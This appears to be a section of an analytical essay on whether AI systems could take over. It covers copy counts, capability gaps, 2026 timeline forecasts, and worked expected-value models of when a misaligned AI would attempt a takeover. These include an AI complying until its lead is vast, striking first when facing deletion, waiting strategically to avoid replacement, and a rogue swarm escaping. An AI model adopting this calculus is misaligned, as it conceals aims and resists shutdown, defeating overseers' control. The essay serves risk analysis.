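A reader of Karnofsky's essay suggested a rougher check based on text. A company that spends as much on running a model as it spent on training it can produce about as much text as the model read in training, give or take a factor of ten. If the model read 50 trillion fragments, about 32,000 copies could write that much in a year of non-stop writing. This is far below 3.2 million because reading 50 trillion fragments once would use only about 3% of the 10^27 operations. The rest would have to go into something else, such as practising on problems, or into a larger model that needs more computing to run. So the computing used to train a current model could probably run between tens of thousands and a few million copies.

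A few million would match the "millions of instances" in Amodei's description of powerful AI, but would be only about a hundredth of Karnofsky's population. The calculation leaves out the computers that the company didn't use for training, so the number could be much higher. Deliberately keeping the number low would help only while the restriction held. If people limited human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, one system that escaped could copy itself onto the rest. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

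A huge population of AI systems would also be hard to use. A company that suddenly gained a million employees would have to decide what each should do, who should check the results, and how to stop them undoing each other's work. Designing one aircraft is harder to divide into separate jobs than watching a city through a million cameras. AI managers could do much of the organising, although the teams that Paliskara and colleagues tested lost a lot of value through poor coordination.

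A government that expected a rival to gain hundreds of millions of skilled AI workers would try to steal the model, cut off the rival's chip supply or sabotage the project. The first developer might have six months to two years before others caught up, and might use much of its computing power for weapons and surveillance. This rivalry could make a takeover easier, because governments might build guarded sites with their own power supplies to protect their AI from one another. Misaligned systems inside those sites would then have the secure headquarters that Karnofsky expects them to need.

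Numbers alone are therefore a fairly weak reason to think AI systems could take control. Human-level systems would have little technology that people couldn't understand and copy, so they would need most of the world's AI to join them and much of the world's machinery to run without people. But a few million copies might be enough if they already ran the power companies and supply depots.

### Somewhat better than the best people

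An AI with a moderate lead would outperform top experts at most tasks and work several times as fast, but other AI systems would be close rivals. People could still follow its reasoning given enough time, but they would often have to act before they had finished checking it. The conquistadors arguably had a lead of this kind, and they needed allies.

An AI with expert knowledge of every field could immediately notice that a result in chemistry solved a problem in engineering, a connection that human specialists might take years to make. Its abilities would probably be uneven, though. MIRI expects weaker AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. An AI's average ability is therefore a poor guide to whether a takeover would work, because its weakest skill could make the attempt fail. For example, an AI that was brilliant at hacking but couldn't run a warehouse would still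 need people to run it.

This stage might be short. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, estimate that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times. If the new workers did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. A company with 3,000 researchers would gain 300 million AI workers, close to Karnofsky's figure. With 3 million copies, its workforce would grow only 1,000 times, which would still be an extraordinary change but makes "under a year" less certain.

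Loyal AI would be most valuable at this stage. People with trustworthy systems almost as good as the attacker's would have a reasonable chance of stopping it. Without such systems, they would be relying on the attacker to make mistakes.

### Humans and chimpanzees

A vast lead would be like the one humans have over chimpanzees, who have no say in whether people cut down their forests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has used this comparison for years. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that a superintelligence would win even though nobody can say exactly how. Similarly, an amateur can be sure of losing to the best chess program without predicting its moves.

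MIRI gives several reasons to expect AI to go far beyond people, besides fast hardware and how quickly AI mastered Go. Computers can have much more working memory than a brain, and engineers can redesign a program that is already in use. The evolution of human brains was more constrained, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which can widen only so far before it interferes with walking. These are good reasons to doubt that progress will stop at human level, but they don't show how much extra power each further step would bring.

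The chimpanzee comparison offers an answer based on only one pair of species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* considers others. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't reshape the forest to prevent it. There seems to be no general rule that the cleverest animal controls its surroundings. Humans may have crossed some threshold that chimpanzees haven't. AI might cross another, but the essay's author has seen no reason to be as much as 90% confident that it would.

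One popular candidate for the threshold is the ability to accumulate knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson, the researcher Katja Grace, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued in different ways that human power comes much more from culture, institutions and tools built up over generations than from individual cleverness. A person raised by chimpanzees, for example, would have very little power over the world. Modern humans also lived without farming or writing for most of the past 200,000 years, which supports this view.

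But unlike that person, AI doesn't start from nothing. Current models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. (One reader of the essay doubted that the same training methods would have achieved much in 1950, when there was no internet to learn from.) The critics' better reply is that people would share AI's advantages, so a hostile AI would face people with libraries, armies and AI systems of their own.

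That reply works only if people's AI is loyal and keeping people in charge doesn't slow it down too much. In chess, a person working with a program could for some years beat the program alone, but programs are now so strong that the person adds almost nothing. If war or research went the same way, people would have to choose between directing their AI and letting it keep up with the enemy's.

AI could also accumulate knowledge faster than people do. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, and much of what the expert knows is lost at death. Copying an AI might take minutes, and the copy would know everything the original did. A civilisation that learned in one year what its neighbours learned in a thousand would soon be beyond them for most practical purposes. Another reader of the essay therefore seems too confident in arguing that, because a species either accumulates knowledge or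 doesn't, AI could be a faster humanity but could never be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees.

Greater intelligence helps less in some contests. If two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly can't turn will beat a cleverer one who can. People might similarly deter an AI with a threat they couldn't withdraw, but only if the AI believed the threat and couldn't disable it.

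### How months become years

The same lead in time produces a larger capability gap when research moves faster. If AI speeds up research tenfold, a developer three months ahead of its rival is ahead by thirty months of progress at the usual pace. Suppose AI systems normally become twice as capable each year by some measure. A three-month lead would then make the leader's system about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's at the usual pace, and about 5.7 times as capable at ten times that pace.

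According to Cotra, the leading American companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. The pace of progress may already be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR's researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of their reasoning. If the central estimate is right, a three-month lead is now worth about six months of progress at the historical pace.

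Some people expect such a lead to become unbeatable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so even a small initial lead is enough.

That depends on progress continuing to accelerate. If the pace settled at ten times the usual pace for everyone, the rival would stay three months behind, and the leader's system would stay 5.7 times as capable as the rival's. If progress slowed because chips or ideas ran short, the rival would close most of the gap. Either way, the rival would reach the leader's present position in three months, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly or hold the rival back. The gap grows fastest when only the leader has automated its research. Three months of research at ten times the rival's pace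 would then add 27 months of ordinary progress to the lead.

How much this matters for a takeover depends on whether better AI quickly produces better physical technology. Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, thinks much of the disagreement about AI risk stems from this question. People who expect a fast transition think AI will improve its own software for some months and then invent, within months or even days, what would have taken humans centuries. People who expect a slower one think this self-improvement won't speed up much until machines also do the physical work of making chips and other equipment, but that it will still transform the world within a few years. Many sceptics expect science to go only modestly faster. A six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it became a lead of centuries in weapons, but if it became a lead of two years, a rival with nuclear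 weapons could probably still deter an attack.

The case for a decisive advantage is harder to defend if progress is gradual. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* revisits an earlier argument that one party could come to dominate the world even if AI developed like a much faster Industrial Revolution. Its author concedes that a key step in that argument was flawed.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether a race to AGI would have one winner. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work.) If AI advanced through numbered levels of capability, a system at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no great advantage over one at level 29. People who expect one winner seem to assume that some level will dominate everything below it. Rivals can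 also stay close by training their models on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model. Most estimates put AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, and a company needs a five to withstand the most determined efforts of a powerful state. A country that feared domination might also bomb the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, partly because AI could help companies improve their security.

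Their doubts mainly concern whether one country could dominate the others, and only partly apply to AI takeover. If Chinese spies stole an American model, the gap between the countries would shrink, but if the model was misaligned, it would be running in both. Sabotage is more useful than theft against a takeover because it slows an AI down whoever the AI is loyal to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion might leave no human group with a decisive advantage, because the developer could lose control of its own systems, and in that case an AI might have the advantage instead.

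### When AI might pass the best experts

Several forecasters expect a large gap much sooner than they did a few months ago. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They think AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate, published only days earlier. From it, they calculate that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it did historically. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

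Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz warns that people are often talking about different milestones, such as AI taking over AI research, AI changing the physical world, and human decisions no longer making a difference. These milestones could be months or years apart.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more alarmed. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario: a rogue AI swarm takes over the company that built it and escapes, and billions of superhuman copies then seize the infrastructure that runs on the internet. The computing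 behind one current model could support only about a thousandth as many copies, so the swarm would also need far more computers or far more efficient models.

In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, but both thought that even 20% called for a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

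Several of these forecasts draw on the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Earlier forecasts also have a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had overestimated progress in 2025, but their model's forecast for late 2026 was too low.

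### When an attempt would be worth the risk

The size of the gap also affects whether an AI would attempt a takeover, because under Carlsmith's inequality an attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is above some minimum.

Suppose an AI values winning at 100, complying at 40 and failing at −20. Failing is worth least because people would respond by retraining the AI to want something else. Complying is worth 60 more than failing, and winning 120 more, so the AI would try to take control only if its chance of success were above 60/120, or 50%. If that chance were 5% at rough parity, 40% with a moderate lead and 95% with a vast one, the AI would comply until its lead became vast and then try to take control, without any change in its aims.

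An AI with nothing to lose has a much lower threshold. If people were about to delete it, complying would leave it no better off than a failed attempt, so any chance of success would justify trying. Such a system might act while the gap was still small, and so might one that overrated its chances. Most of these attempts would fail, giving people a warning and some practice in responding. But the failures would also remove the reckless systems, and people might think the remaining ones were safe when they were only being patient.

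A patient AI would compare attempting a takeover now with attempting it later. Suppose the AI in the example has a 50% chance of success today and would have a 90% chance in a year. An attempt today is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−20), or 40, and an attempt in a year would be worth 88. If there is a 25% chance that people replace the AI before then, and it values being replaced at 0, waiting is worth 0.75 × 88, or 66, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 60%, waiting is worth only about 35, and the AI does better by acting now or by complying. AI companies often replace their models within months, so a model would have little time to wait, though this matters less if it expects its successor to share its aims.

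Competition from other AIs adds to the pressure. One reader of Karnofsky's essay suggested that an AI might need to wait only ten weeks. Another replied that ten weeks would not be enough to build the robots the AI would need to survive without people.

People can raise the threshold by making compliance more attractive. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns the same reward at every step until people shut it down, which they can't do once it has seized control. In one example, the chance of a shutdown is 1% per step, and the AI values each step's reward 1% less than the one before. Complying is then worth about 50 times one step's reward, and seizing control about 99 times, minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover.

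Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If takeovers can fail, failure is worth nothing and the attempt itself carries no penalty, the AI needs a chance of success above 50/99, or about 51%, to prefer takeover. If people cut the chance of a shutdown to 0.1% per step, complying becomes worth about 91. The threshold then rises to about 92%, so an AI that trusted people to keep it running would want to be almost certain of success before it tried.

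Fear has the opposite effect, because people who suspect an AI are more likely to shut it down, which gives it more reason to attack first. In Saklakov's model, peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting. Yet people can't safely take this approach very far, since promising never to switch an AI off would remove one of their main defences. The approach also does little to restrain an AI with enormous ambitions. If the AI in the first example valued winning at 10,000 instead of 100, its threshold would fall from 50% to 0.6%, and nothing people could realistically offer would raise it much.

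### Do many steps make success unlikely?

Steckler and others doubt that a takeover would succeed, because so many things would have to go right. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is a well-known attempt to quantify this kind of reasoning. It divided the danger up to 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplied together, these give about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The second 40%, which is closest to the question here, is the chance that misaligned AI already causing great harm by seeking power would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity.

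The assumption that the earlier claims are true is easy to forget. If a takeover needs five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.6^5, or about 8%.

Now suppose that everything depends on the capability gap. There is a 50% chance of a large gap, which makes each step 90% likely to succeed, and a 50% chance of a small one, which makes each step 30% likely. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is now

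0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.3^5, or about 30%.

The total is almost four times as high because the steps all depend on the size of the gap, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The first step has a 60% chance of success. If it succeeds, a large gap becomes more likely, and the chance for the second step rises to 75%. With each further success, the chance for the next step rises again, to 84%, 88% and then 89%.

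Success at one step can also make success at another less likely. An AI that builds thousands of weapons needs large factories, which make it harder to stay hidden. If two steps each have a 60% chance and are independent, both succeed 36% of the time. If success at one makes success at the other as unlikely as possible, both succeed only 20% of the time. So multiplying the chances as if the steps were independent can overestimate the chance that both succeed, as well as underestimate it.

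In the five-step example, almost all of the 30% comes from the large gap, and the small gap contributes about a tenth of a percentage point. If the chance of a large gap were 10% instead of 50%, the total would fall to about 6%. Two people who agreed on the chance of each step at each gap size could therefore still reach very different totals if they disagreed about how far ahead AI will get. The small gap would matter more to someone who thought that large numbers of AI systems, or people's dependence on AI, could make up for it. If each step had a 60% chance even with a small gap, the total would be about 33% with a 50% chance of a large gap, and about 13% with a 10% chance.
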